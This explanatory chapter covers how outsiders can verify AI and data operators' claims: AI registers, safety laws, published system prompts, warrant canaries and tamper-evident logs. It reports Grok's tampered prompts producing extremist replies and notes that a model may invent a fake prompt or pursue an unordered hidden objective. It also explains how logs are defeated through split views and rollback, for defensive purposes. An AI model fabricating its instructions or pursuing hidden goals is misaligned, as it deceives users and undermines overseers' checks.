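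A benefits office could make this sort of comparison much easier by publishing how many messages it passes to fraud investigators each year, if the fraud team separately published how each of its investigations began. Should the office report zero and the fraud team list 40 cases that started with a claimant's message, one of them would have to explain the difference. This test would work best if the two teams kept their records independently.

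### System cards and published prompts

A *system card* is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, risks and safety test results, published with the model. System cards contain information that outsiders could hardly get otherwise, such as Anthropic's figure for rare misbehaviour, but readers can't check it. Behaviour specifications like OpenAI's Model Spec are easier to test, since anyone can see whether a model's answers follow a given rule.

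Standard questionnaires make companies' descriptions easier to compare, but not easier to verify. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered a fixed set of questions, including one about how it protects privacy. It described how it limits personal information in training and said it otherwise uses personal data as its privacy policy describes. A user who wanted to know where her messages go would have to read that policy and trust it.

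System prompts look more promising because they are plain text that anyone can read. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after an incident on 14 May 2025. Grok, which answers users' questions on the social network X, started bringing up the far-right claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users soon noticed and shared the replies.

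xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process, and xAI didn't name anyone. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

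People discovered the change because the new instruction affected answers that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect the prompt.

Publishing prompts helps critics object to an instruction before it causes trouble and compare each version with the last. But the file on GitHub is only a copy, and readers can't tell from it whether xAI's servers use the same text. The company could change the live prompt without updating the file, or use a different prompt in one country or for a few hours. Even an honest operator usually has software that assembles the full prompt for each conversation, adding things like search results or details about the user.

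In July 2025, when xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. A reader who checked only the published prompts could have missed those instructions.

A tester can ask the chatbot to repeat its prompt. In February 2025, users who did this found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI again blamed an employee. But a model may refuse or make up a plausible prompt. If the same model is available through an API, the tester can also run the published prompt there and compare the answers with the product's, using a statistical test like the one Gao and colleagues developed. A clear difference would justify asking the operator for an explanation. Matching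 answers would be decent evidence that the product uses the published prompt for ordinary questions, but they wouldn't rule out an instruction that applies only to certain users or topics.

### Registers with missing entries

A claimant who doesn't know which system reads her messages needs a list of systems before any other document can help her. The Dutch and British governments each publish one.

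For *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or had used. They named 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public register. Some of the omissions were legitimate, because 167 systems were still experimental and, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes, not every system had to be registered. But the Court found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. As with the missing hiring audits in New York City, an outsider can't tell which omissions are legitimate.

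The Dutch register has since grown. *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), counted 1,000 registered algorithms and called for registration to become compulsory for government bodies. Without a new count of the systems in use, the larger number doesn't show what share is still unregistered.

The UK's register, which includes DWP's journal tool, uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments were slow to adopt it. Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* describes a rival register that the charity compiled from the work of journalists, academics and campaigners. The rival register listed 55 automated tools when the official one had only 7 records, none of them from DWP or the Home Office.

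Government policy, though not law, now makes registration mandatory for central departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. *Designing transparency for government AI*, published in 2026, counts 125 records, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has since counted 136 from 73 bodies. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray explained that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. This gives departments a strong reason to register new projects, but probably less reason to register tools that need no new funding. Murray also acknowledged that there is no mandatory central count of AI tools, so nobody can calculate the share of missing entries as the Dutch auditors did.

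Some information is missing on purpose because the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* exempts information that could prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people game a process. A tool for finding benefit fraud could plausibly qualify on more than one of these grounds. An entry is therefore evidence that a tool exists, but the claimant can't rely on a missing entry to mean that no tool scans her messages for fraud.

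### What AI companies must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

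New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Both laws leave much of a framework's content to the company that writes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so demanding standards don't fully explain the low scores.

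Stelling and colleagues criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies often attach to serious steps like pausing development. Vague wording matters more now that a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of SB 53 remains legally unclear. A company that promises little also has fewer commitments it could break. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, which readers could only discover by comparing old and new versions.

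The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a cautious company with a short framework could score badly. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped develop the standard they applied, and companies may have revised their frameworks since the scoring. Still, Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 marks, so readers can dispute a particular mark without dismissing the whole assessment.

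These laws offer the benefits claimant very little, because they concern disasters and bind the company that builds a model, not an office that uses one. If the office sent her message to the fraud team, neither law would require anyone to report it.

### What an accurate report leaves out

A report covers only the categories that its publisher chose or the law prescribed. OpenAI's count of government requests excludes information the company sends out on its own initiative and subpoenas in civil lawsuits, which have a separate process (OpenAI, 2026). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes reports of child abuse material to the police. That was about 160 times the number of government requests. OpenAI publishes the number of child abuse reports separately, but its transparency page doesn't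 give the number of cases it refers to the police over threats of violence.

Counts of outside demands also don't show how companies themselves handle conversations. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* summarises a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers train on consumer chats by default, and all five allow people to read conversations for purposes such as safety and quality. They promise in some form not to sell user data, but still share it with contractors, such as cloud companies and firms that review chats. A user could read "0 government requests" and wrongly conclude that no one outside the company had seen her messages.

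Secrecy rules also allow US companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI gave 0–249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic, which publishes its range a year late, gave 0–99 for the whole of 2024. A company that received no such demands could therefore publish the same report as one that received 90. Some operators try to get around this with a warrant canary in their reports. Anthropic promises to tell users when a government asks for their data, except in emergencies or where it believes the law forbids it, so users who haven't been notified can't be sure that no government has asked for their data.

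Finally, an operator can't report what it doesn't know. Suppose a fraud investigator borrows a colleague's login and reads the benefits office's message archive. The office could then publicly report in good faith that no claimant's message had reached the fraud team.

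## Warrant canaries

Sometimes an operator knows what happened to a user's messages but isn't allowed to tell her. In the United States, the FBI can send a company a *national security letter* (NSL), which demands certain customer records without a judge's prior approval. It often comes with a *gag order*, which forbids the company to disclose even that the letter exists. Ordinary search warrants can come with gags too. A gag may last for years. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, challenged an NSL in court in 2004 and could not publicly identify himself until 2010. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024) studied these letters and note that such secrecy makes abuses hard to identify.

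A *warrant canary* lets an operator reveal a secret order without announcing it:

1. Before any order arrives, the operator publishes a dated, signed statement that it has received none, and promises to renew the statement regularly.
2. An order arrives with a gag, so the operator can't mention it.
3. When the next renewal is due, the statement would be false, so the operator publishes nothing.
4. Readers notice the missing renewal and infer that an order has come.

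The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did. According to *What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide by the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, no law stops a company from listing the orders it hasn't received, because a gag applies only once an order arrives.

Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* traces warrant canaries to Steven Schear, who suggested in a Yahoo discussion group in 2002 that customers should ask their internet provider whether anyone had accessed their data. Schear believed a court could make the provider keep quiet but couldn't make it lie. The storage company rsync.net was an early and prominent publisher of a regular warrant canary.

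### What a good canary needs

Readers must be able to tell a deliberate lapse from an accident. The most useful precaution is a fixed renewal date. artist.tools' *Warrant canary* (2026), dated 13 July, promises an update by 1 October and tells readers what to assume if none appears. The wording should also be narrow, with a separate line for each kind of order, so that a minor event doesn't invalidate the whole statement.

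A digital signature shows that the operator wrote the statement, but not when. An operator could sign a year of canaries in January and let software publish them, and the series would continue even if a secret order arrived in March. Some operators therefore include the day's news headlines, which nobody could have known earlier. The artist.tools canary adds a clause ruling out automated publishing.

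Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows why the date matters. Its transparency report for the first half of 2021 lists things the company has never done. One saved copy describes the list as accurate as of 11 July 2026, and another as of 18 August 2026. Software probably fills in the current date whenever someone opens the page. If so, the date is no evidence that anyone at Cloudflare has checked the list recently.

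EFF recommends waiting at least a few months between the period a canary covers and its publication, so that an operator that receives an order has time to ask a court whether it must keep publishing. This delay also means that readers learn of the order months late.

### What readers could conclude from real lapses

Apple was the first major company to publish a canary. In 2013 it stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the US government used to collect phone records in bulk. The statement was missing from Apple's next two reports, which people noticed in September 2014 (The Intercept, 2015). Readers could conclude very little from the omission, which Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, considers a probable false alarm because Apple had changed the format of its reports.

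Reddit left its canary out of the annual report it published in March 2016. When users asked about it, chief executive Steve Huffman said he was following advice not to comment either way, according to Meyer (2016), *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order*. A company that had forgotten the line would have had no obvious reason to answer like that, so it was reasonable to infer that Reddit had received a secret order. The security expert Bruce Schneier drew the same inference but couldn't see what to do with the information. In Schneier (2016), *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, he pointed out that a national security letter can affect one user or millions, and that nobody outside knew how many this one affected or whether Reddit was fighting it. A user who noticed the missing canary may therefore have had little more reason than before to think the FBI had asked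 for her own data.

The case of Riseup, a collective that provided email to roughly 150,000 users, many of them activists, is more informative because the truth came out later. Riseup renewed its canary "approximately once per quarter", but by late November 2016 it hadn't done so since 16 August. Some users read hidden messages into its tweets and concluded that the government had compromised the service. The Intercept (2016) found that the ten earlier updates had come at intervals of just over two months to more than four, so the canary wasn't yet clearly late. A member of the collective agreed that the canary should have had a specific date. Riseup denied having received a national security letter or any other national security order, but wouldn't comment on whether anyone had requested user data since August.

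In February 2017 Riseup (2017) explained that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, both covered by a gag order. One concerned the contact address of a group that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline, and the other an account used for ransomware. Users had correctly inferred that there was a secret order, but it did not involve surveillance of activists, as some had feared. The canary was so broad that the warrants prevented Riseup from renewing it, even though few users would have wanted to protect the criminals involved. Riseup then limited the canary to events that could compromise its users' security, and no longer mentioned gag orders or NSLs. This should cause fewer false panics, but users may not be able to tell from the canary if Riseup receives similar warrants in future.

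Explaining a change to a canary doesn't necessarily reassure readers either. In 2018 the storage company SpiderOak announced that it was moving from a canary to a transparency report. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, argued that SpiderOak had either received a national security letter (NSL) or misunderstood how canaries work, and that no one could tell which. An employee wrote in the comments that SpiderOak had received no NSL and had never taken the canary down. Some readers refused to believe him, since a company under a gag order might have said the same.

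### Why Canary Watch closed

A canary's lapse is useless if nobody notices it, so in 2015 EFF and four partners, including the Freedom of the Press Foundation and New York University's law school, launched Canary Watch. The website listed canaries and monitored them for changes. It began with 11 and had almost 70 when the partners stopped monitoring a year later.

EFF announced that the project had met its goals and that internet users could now do the monitoring themselves, as the quick spread of the Reddit news suggested. But it also described many problems. Operators updated canaries days or weeks late, moved them to new addresses or changed the grammar. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged, and others disappeared along with the whole website. Almost every canary was unique, and some were PDFs or images, so software couldn't easily track them. All this caused many false alarms.

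A later attempt to fix the problem also failed. The Dutch foundation NLnet awarded a grant to *Canarytail*, a project to standardise and automate canaries, but the work did not take place as planned.

### How much a lapse should change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented figures shows how much damage false alarms do. Suppose that in one quarter 2% of operators receive a secret order. Of those, 60% let their canary lapse, while the rest keep renewing it out of caution or fear. Of the operators without an order, 5% let theirs lapse through neglect.

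Among 1,000 such operators, 20 have an order and 12 of these let the canary lapse. Of the other 980, 49 simply forget. A reader who sees a lapse is therefore looking at one of 61 operators, 12 of which have an order. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(order | lapse) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

A lapse raises the probability of an order from 2% to about 20%, so about four lapses in five are false alarms. A renewal lowers the probability to (0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.95), or about 0.9%. This gives limited reassurance because the probability was already low.

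The next table keeps the other figures and changes only the rate of neglect.

| Operators without an order that let the canary lapse | Chance of an order after a lapse | Chance of an order after a renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 55% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 2% | 2% |

In the bottom row, operators without an order let their canaries lapse as often as operators with one, so the canary carries no information. Riseup's irregular renewals had a similar effect. A reader in November 2016 couldn't learn much from a gap of three and a half months because Riseup had previously left a longer one.

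Forgotten renewals mainly make a lapse less reliable as a warning. The reassurance from a renewal depends more on how many operators with an order would stop renewing. If lawyers deterred most of them, so that only 10% stopped instead of 60%, a renewal would reduce the probability of an order only from 2% to 1.9%, and a lapse would raise it only to about 4%.

A reader can improve her estimate by asking the operator, because one who merely forgot can publish a fresh statement the next day. Suppose that after public questions, only a tenth of the operators who forgot fail to publish a new statement, but all of those who stopped because of an order do. That leaves about 5 false alarms and 12 real ones, so the chance of an order rises to roughly 70%. Huffman's careful answer was therefore better evidence than the missing line in Reddit's report.

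### Whether a government can force a renewal

Canaries work only if the state can't order an operator to keep publishing one. In the United States, the legal argument against such an order rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. EFF cites a ruling that New Hampshire could not require its citizens to have the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their number plates. Courts have sometimes allowed compulsory statements in commerce, such as warnings on cigarette packets, but have tended to require that the statements be true. EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld a compelled false statement.

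Wexler developed this into a fuller defence in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. Outside commerce, when the government forces someone to make a true statement to convey the government's message, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that its measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Wexler argues that a forced lie should face at least the same test, and that the government might fail the tailoring requirement. It already lets companies report the number of national security demands they receive in broad bands, so it could let a company with a canary report a band instead of forcing it to lie. The government could reply that switching to a band would still reveal that the company had received at least one order, which may be what the government needs to hide.

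She also argues that canaries weaken one of the government's main defences of gags, that they suppress only information the government supplied. A company with a canary was already speaking before any agent contacted it. But she concedes that if courts upheld gags under the strictest constitutional test, they would probably also let the government force companies to renew their canaries.

Schneier doubts that judges would take warrant canaries seriously. He called them a "high-school trick" but admitted that they seemed to be working so far. Technically Private quotes his fuller objection, in which he imagines a secret warrant that expressly forbids the recipient to trigger its canary. Moxie Marlinspike, co-creator of the messaging app Signal, said every lawyer he had spoken to expected a deliberate lapse to have the same legal consequences as an outright announcement.

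The main question is whether letting a canary lapse counts as silence or as a message. Schneier makes a good case that it is a message, because the operator has told readers in advance what a missing renewal means. But the only way to prevent that message is to make someone sign a false statement, and Wexler's argument is strongest on this point. A court could also avoid forcing a false statement by letting the canary lapse and punishing the operator afterwards.

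No US court seems to have settled whether companies have a right to publish a warrant canary. Twitter came closest with a lawsuit in October 2014, which Just Security described at the time as an attempt to get judicial endorsement of that right. Twitter wanted to publish figures on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013, which the FBI had redacted from its draft report. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and carefully reviewed classified material, but still ruled against Twitter. EFF called the decision a new low in judicial deference to national security claims. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in January 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *X Corp. v. Garland*).

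The ruling doesn't decide whether canaries are legal, because the FBI had stopped Twitter from publishing true figures and hadn't asked it to publish false ones. But it weakens Wexler's defence. She hoped strict scrutiny would protect canaries, and the government has now passed that test using evidence the public can't see.

Other countries can ban canaries. In 2015 Australia made it an offence to disclose whether a journalist information warrant exists. These warrants let agencies search a journalist's phone and internet records for a source. A statement that no such warrant has arrived is therefore illegal. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* notes that the legal assumption behind canaries does not hold there for several types of warrant.

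### Canaries about changes to a model

Most canaries list types of legal order, such as national security letters (NSLs), so they would miss much of what an AI user might worry about. An NSL can demand records such as email addresses and phone numbers, but it gives the FBI no power to make a company retrain a model. If a government used some other power to do that, a canary about NSLs would remain true and wouldn't alert users.

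An AI provider could instead list things it hasn't done under a secret order. Separate lines might state that no government had secretly required it:

- to change how a model treats a particular subject or group of people
- to add instructions to a system prompt without telling users
- to report everyone who raises a certain topic

Cloudflare's canary is a precedent because it covers the company's own conduct. Cloudflare (2026) lists six things it has never done, including modifying customers' content or weakening its encryption at the request of law enforcement or another third party, and giving a law enforcement organisation a feed of the content passing through its network. Complying with even an informal request would make some of these statements false, so they cover more than legal orders that Cloudflare is barred from disclosing. Cloudflare has said it publishes the list so that it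 can warn customers by removing a statement, and to let anyone considering such a request know that it would be unwelcome.

The list used to have a seventh line, which stated that Cloudflare had never terminated a customer or taken down content because of political pressure. Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 but kept the line, adding an asterisk and an explanation. In August 2019 it dropped 8chan, a forum it linked to murderous attacks, and that December Cloudflare's *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* (2019) withdrew the line. The company admitted that it could have argued that the 8chan decision wasn't due to political pressure, but thought it wrong to parse its promise that closely. No secret order was involved, so without Cloudflare's explanation, readers who treated every withdrawn line as a sign of one would have been misled.

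A canary would be even harder to word for a model than for a network. AI companies change their models constantly, sometimes after discussions with governments. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US government assess its models' capabilities before release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. If such an assessment led OpenAI to fix a security flaw, a statement that it had never changed a model at a government's request would become false for a harmless reason, as Riseup's did. A statement limited to changes that the company may not disclose would avoid this. But the more precisely a canary identifies an order, the more likely a court is to treat a lapse as disclosure. Technically Private argues that companies therefore have an incentive to keep their canaries vague.

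Governments put pressure on AI companies over what their models may do. A 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office to the US defence secretary describes the secretary's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide its services. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bernama (2026) reported that in June the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that Anthropic cut off access for everyone at short notice. Both disputes were public, so no canary was needed to reveal them. They are evidence that a secret order about a model is conceivable, but not that one exists.

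None of the large AI developers appears to publish a canary. OpenAI and Anthropic report national security demands only in bands, and Anthropic's band was 0–99 for both 2023 and 2024. EFF argues that a company that reports a band must have received at least one order, because otherwise it would not have to use the government's formula. This is plausible for Pinterest, which reported exactly zero until it switched to 0–249 in 2015. The argument is much weaker for a company that has always used a band, perhaps to avoid ever having to make a revealing switch.

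Users have asked at least one smaller provider, the AI service Venice, for a canary. A request on its feedback site, titled *Warrant Canary*, includes a draft written by the chatbot DeepSeek. One line would declare that Venice had "not modified systems to enable surveillance", and readers would assume a gag order if 30 days passed without an update. In November 2026 Venice still listed the request as "Backlog". Another user had posted objections, also written by a chatbot. The strongest is that a government could go to the companies that run Venice's infrastructure instead of to Venice.

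### Breaches that don't affect a canary

Every canary is limited by what its signatory knows. Many AI services run on another company's model and a third company's servers. If a secret order went to the model's supplier, the service could keep renewing its canary in good faith. Even within one company, a gag may stop the employee who receives an order from telling colleagues. Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026), which the data company publishes quarterly under its lawyers' supervision, is explicitly limited to "the best of our knowledge". Requiring signatures from the people who would have to carry out an order, such as the head of engineering, would help, but only if the gag allowed the company to tell them.

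A canary about secret orders also remains true if an operator chooses to break its mandate, or if a model pursues a hidden objective that nobody ordered. At the benefits office, a canary could warn claimants about the court order imagined earlier, which demanded every message that mentioned certain names, but it wouldn't show the claimant whether her own message was among them. It is doubtful that the office would be free to let a canary lapse, because the First Amendment argument protects private speakers from the government, and a public office is part of the government.

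The claimant with a brother on her sofa is worried about the office's own fraud investigators. A manager could give them a login to the message archive without any court order or gag order, so the office could still truthfully renew its canary.

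## Tamper-evident logs

The archive's access records would show a login for the fraud team, provided they were complete and unedited. A *tamper-evident log* is a record whose readers can detect later changes or deletions. It doesn't ensure that an entry was true when the office wrote it. But the office has fewer chances to hide a breach if it must write entries as things happen and can't revise them once a claimant complains.

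### What the log has to contain

To test a scope claim, a log needs at least five pieces of information about each message.

| Field | Entry at the benefits office | Breach it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The claimant's message | Special treatment of messages that mention a lodger |
| Model version | The hash of the weights | A model that no auditor has examined |
| Instructions | The system prompt in force | An added line about undeclared income |
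| Output | The label "not urgent" | A label that the mandate doesn't mention |
| Recipient | Everyone who received or opened the message or its label | A copy to the fraud team |

The recipient matters most to the claimant. A log of the model's activity alone would miss people who open the archive long after the model has finished with a message, so the office would have to log access to the archive too.

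Such a log creates a privacy risk. It would be a second copy of 100,000 messages a month, including the one about the brother on the sofa, and fraud investigators might find it easier to search than the archive. The office can reduce this risk by keeping each message in one place and logging only its hash. It should add a secret random number to each message before hashing it, or anyone could hash likely messages and look for a match. If the office later deletes a message, the log still works, but an auditor can no longer see what it said. The log would still show who wrote to the office and how often.

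### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the office changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide this, the office would have to rewrite every later entry, and the last hash would then differ from the one a reader had saved. If nobody outside the office has saved a recent hash, the office can rebuild the whole chain without detection. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, describes AuditableLLM, a framework that uses a hash chain to record every update to a language model.

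Checking a long chain takes a lot of data. With one entry per message, the benefits office's log would reach 1,048,576 entries in about ten months. To confirm that the first entry is in the chain, a claimant would then need the hashes of all the others, or about 34 megabytes.

A *Merkle tree* reduces this to less than a kilobyte. The office hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and keeps pairing until only one hash, the *root*, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a technical specification for public logs, define the two kinds of hash like this, where ‖ means joining end to end:

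- for an entry, H(0 ‖ entry)
- for a pair, H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the office hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and AB and CD to get the root. A claimant whose entry is C can check that it is in the log using two hashes, D's and AB, which form an *inclusion proof*. She hashes her own entry, combines the result with D's hash to get CD, combines that with AB, and checks whether the result matches the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the large log, with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The claimant learns nothing about other people's messages, because she receives only hashes.

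A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the office adds three entries, E, F and G, and combines them into EFG. The new root is the hash of the old root and EFG. A reader who saved the old root needs only EFG to repeat this calculation. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for the large log.

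Neither proof can confirm that the log never names the fraud team as a recipient. To confirm that, someone has to check the recipients in every entry, then recompute the root to make sure the list of entries is complete. Software can search a million entries quickly and miss none, so this is still far better than sampling, although the search can find only what the office logged.

### The web's public log of certificates

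When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a *certificate*, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that site. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue certificates. If one of them is careless or hacked, an attacker may get a certificate for someone else's site and impersonate it. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. That incident motivated *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that works in four steps:

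1. A certificate authority submits a new certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree, typically within 24 hours.
3. Browsers reject certificates without such timestamps, and many require them from at least two logs.
4. *Monitors* download every new entry, and site owners search for certificates that they never requested.

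The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they give the site's owner a chance to find it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Millions of devices use the Cloudflare service at this address to look up websites. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public mailing list about the certificates on 3 September 2025, and Cloudflare began to investigate the same day. Cloudflare had already received two private reports and mishandled both. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

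Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most programs that use its lookup service don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked with software that trusts Fina. Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for its customers, yet it missed certificates for its own address for a year and a half. Its system didn't raise alerts for numeric addresses, and it raised so many other alerts that staff couldn't review them all. A benefits office that publishes a log therefore also needs somebody who reads it and can recognize a suspicious entry.

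### Events that nobody logs

The easiest way to defeat a log is to leave something out. A case manager could email the claimant's message to an investigator, or the office could give the fraud team a login that bypasses the logging software.

The remedy is to allow an action only if it has been logged. Browsers do this by rejecting unlogged certificates, which works because browser makers, rather than certificate authorities, decide what browsers accept. The benefits office would need a similar outside party, such as a tribunal that refuses evidence from a claimant's message unless the log shows who passed it on. This is weaker than a browser's refusal because investigators could still use the message as a lead to find other evidence.

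A log's operator can also sign a timestamp promising to add an entry and then not add it. Anyone who has the timestamp can ask for an inclusion proof, and if the operator can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence that it broke its promise. Few people ask in practice. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) found no browser that does this check itself, partly because the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Chrome instead checks a random sample of certificates, using timestamps from users who have opted in. Treitz's formal analysis shows that basic Certificate Transparency relies on the log's operator being honest, and that Chrome's kind of auditing can remove the need for this assumption.

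The benefits office could likewise give each claimant a signed receipt for her message. If the message were missing from the log, she could prove it with the receipt. But she wouldn't get a receipt when somebody forwarded the message, so she couldn't prove that the office had failed to log the forwarding.

### Split views and old copies

In a *split view*, the operator shows different logs to different readers. The benefits office could show claimants a log with no mention of the fraud team and keep the real one for itself. Each reader's consistency proofs would succeed, because they compare the log only with what that reader saw before. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their checks this way, so readers have to trust the operator.

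Readers can detect a split view by comparing roots, a practice called *gossip*. If two readers hold different signed roots for the same number of entries, they have proof that the operator cheated. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes a more organised version, in which independent *witnesses* sign a log's current state only after checking that it is consistent with the states they signed before. The cryptography engineer Valsorda notes that newer logs protect against split views better than Certificate Transparency does, and that their users' software checks inclusion proofs itself. *Fortress* (2026) explores whether existing contacts between users, such as those in a messaging app, could replace an outside gossip system or a trusted public bulletin board.

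All these methods need people or organisations that the operator doesn't control. The benefits office, for example, could print each month's root on every letter it sends. A welfare charity that collected a few letters from different claimants would notice if the roots for the same month differed. The charity wouldn't notice an event missing from every version of the log. Treitz also found that gossip alone doesn't remove the need for an honest log.

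A product can have Merkle trees and signed roots without providing this protection. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which logs decisions about what an AI system may do. The paper states that RuntimeGuard-AI V2 has no witnesses or gossip and is only a local evidence mechanism. Such a log could help the office's own auditor, but the office could still show claimants a different one.

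A *rollback* is the reuse of an old log. If the office forwarded a message in March, it could hide this by showing readers a copy of the log from February, and every signature on it would be genuine. A reader who had saved a root from April would notice that the log had shrunk, but a first-time reader has nothing to compare it with. To check that the copy is current, she can send a random number and ask for a signature on that number together with the latest root. Nobody could have known the number in February, so the signature must be new. But a dishonest office could sign the old root again with the new number, so the signature has to come from something the office can't manipulate, such as a witness or protected hardware.

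Even an honestly run log is slightly out of date. Certificate Transparency lets a log's operator serve a root as old as the longest permitted delay for adding entries. With a 24-hour delay, an attacker could use a bad certificate for up to 48 hours before anyone could find it.

### CORDE

In November, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues at the company Acompany published *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). It presents CORDE, a system that addresses all three problems without relying on witnesses. CORDE runs an AI model in a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't read the data inside. Users can check which software is running there through *remote attestation*, a statement signed by the hardware.

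Isolation alone would make an AI agent much less useful, because the agent couldn't search the web or book anything. Isolation would also prevent the provider from investigating failures or misuse. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing addresses the provider's problem by releasing only predefined safety signals. CORDE can release anything, but its "Confine or Declare" rule keeps a user's data inside unless the system first records exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why. The user can read these records, called declarations. The rule also applies to anything derived from the data, such as a summary or a search query.

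CORDE has two parts, each in its own trusted execution environment. The *inference service* runs the model and the agent, and the *ledger service* keeps the declarations. Sending data out takes three steps:

1. The inference service sends the ledger a declaration with the user's identity, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
2. The ledger adds the declaration to its log and confirms this.
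3. The inference service sends the data, which must match the declaration. Each declaration is good for one transmission.

The agent's request goes out only if the ledger confirms the declaration for it. A programming library labels everything derived from a user's data, and an automatic check looks for code that could send labelled data out by another route. When Shiina and colleagues deliberately made declarations fail, the agent's requests didn't go out. In their main experiment, all 13,402 requests that reached outside tools had a matching declaration in the log.

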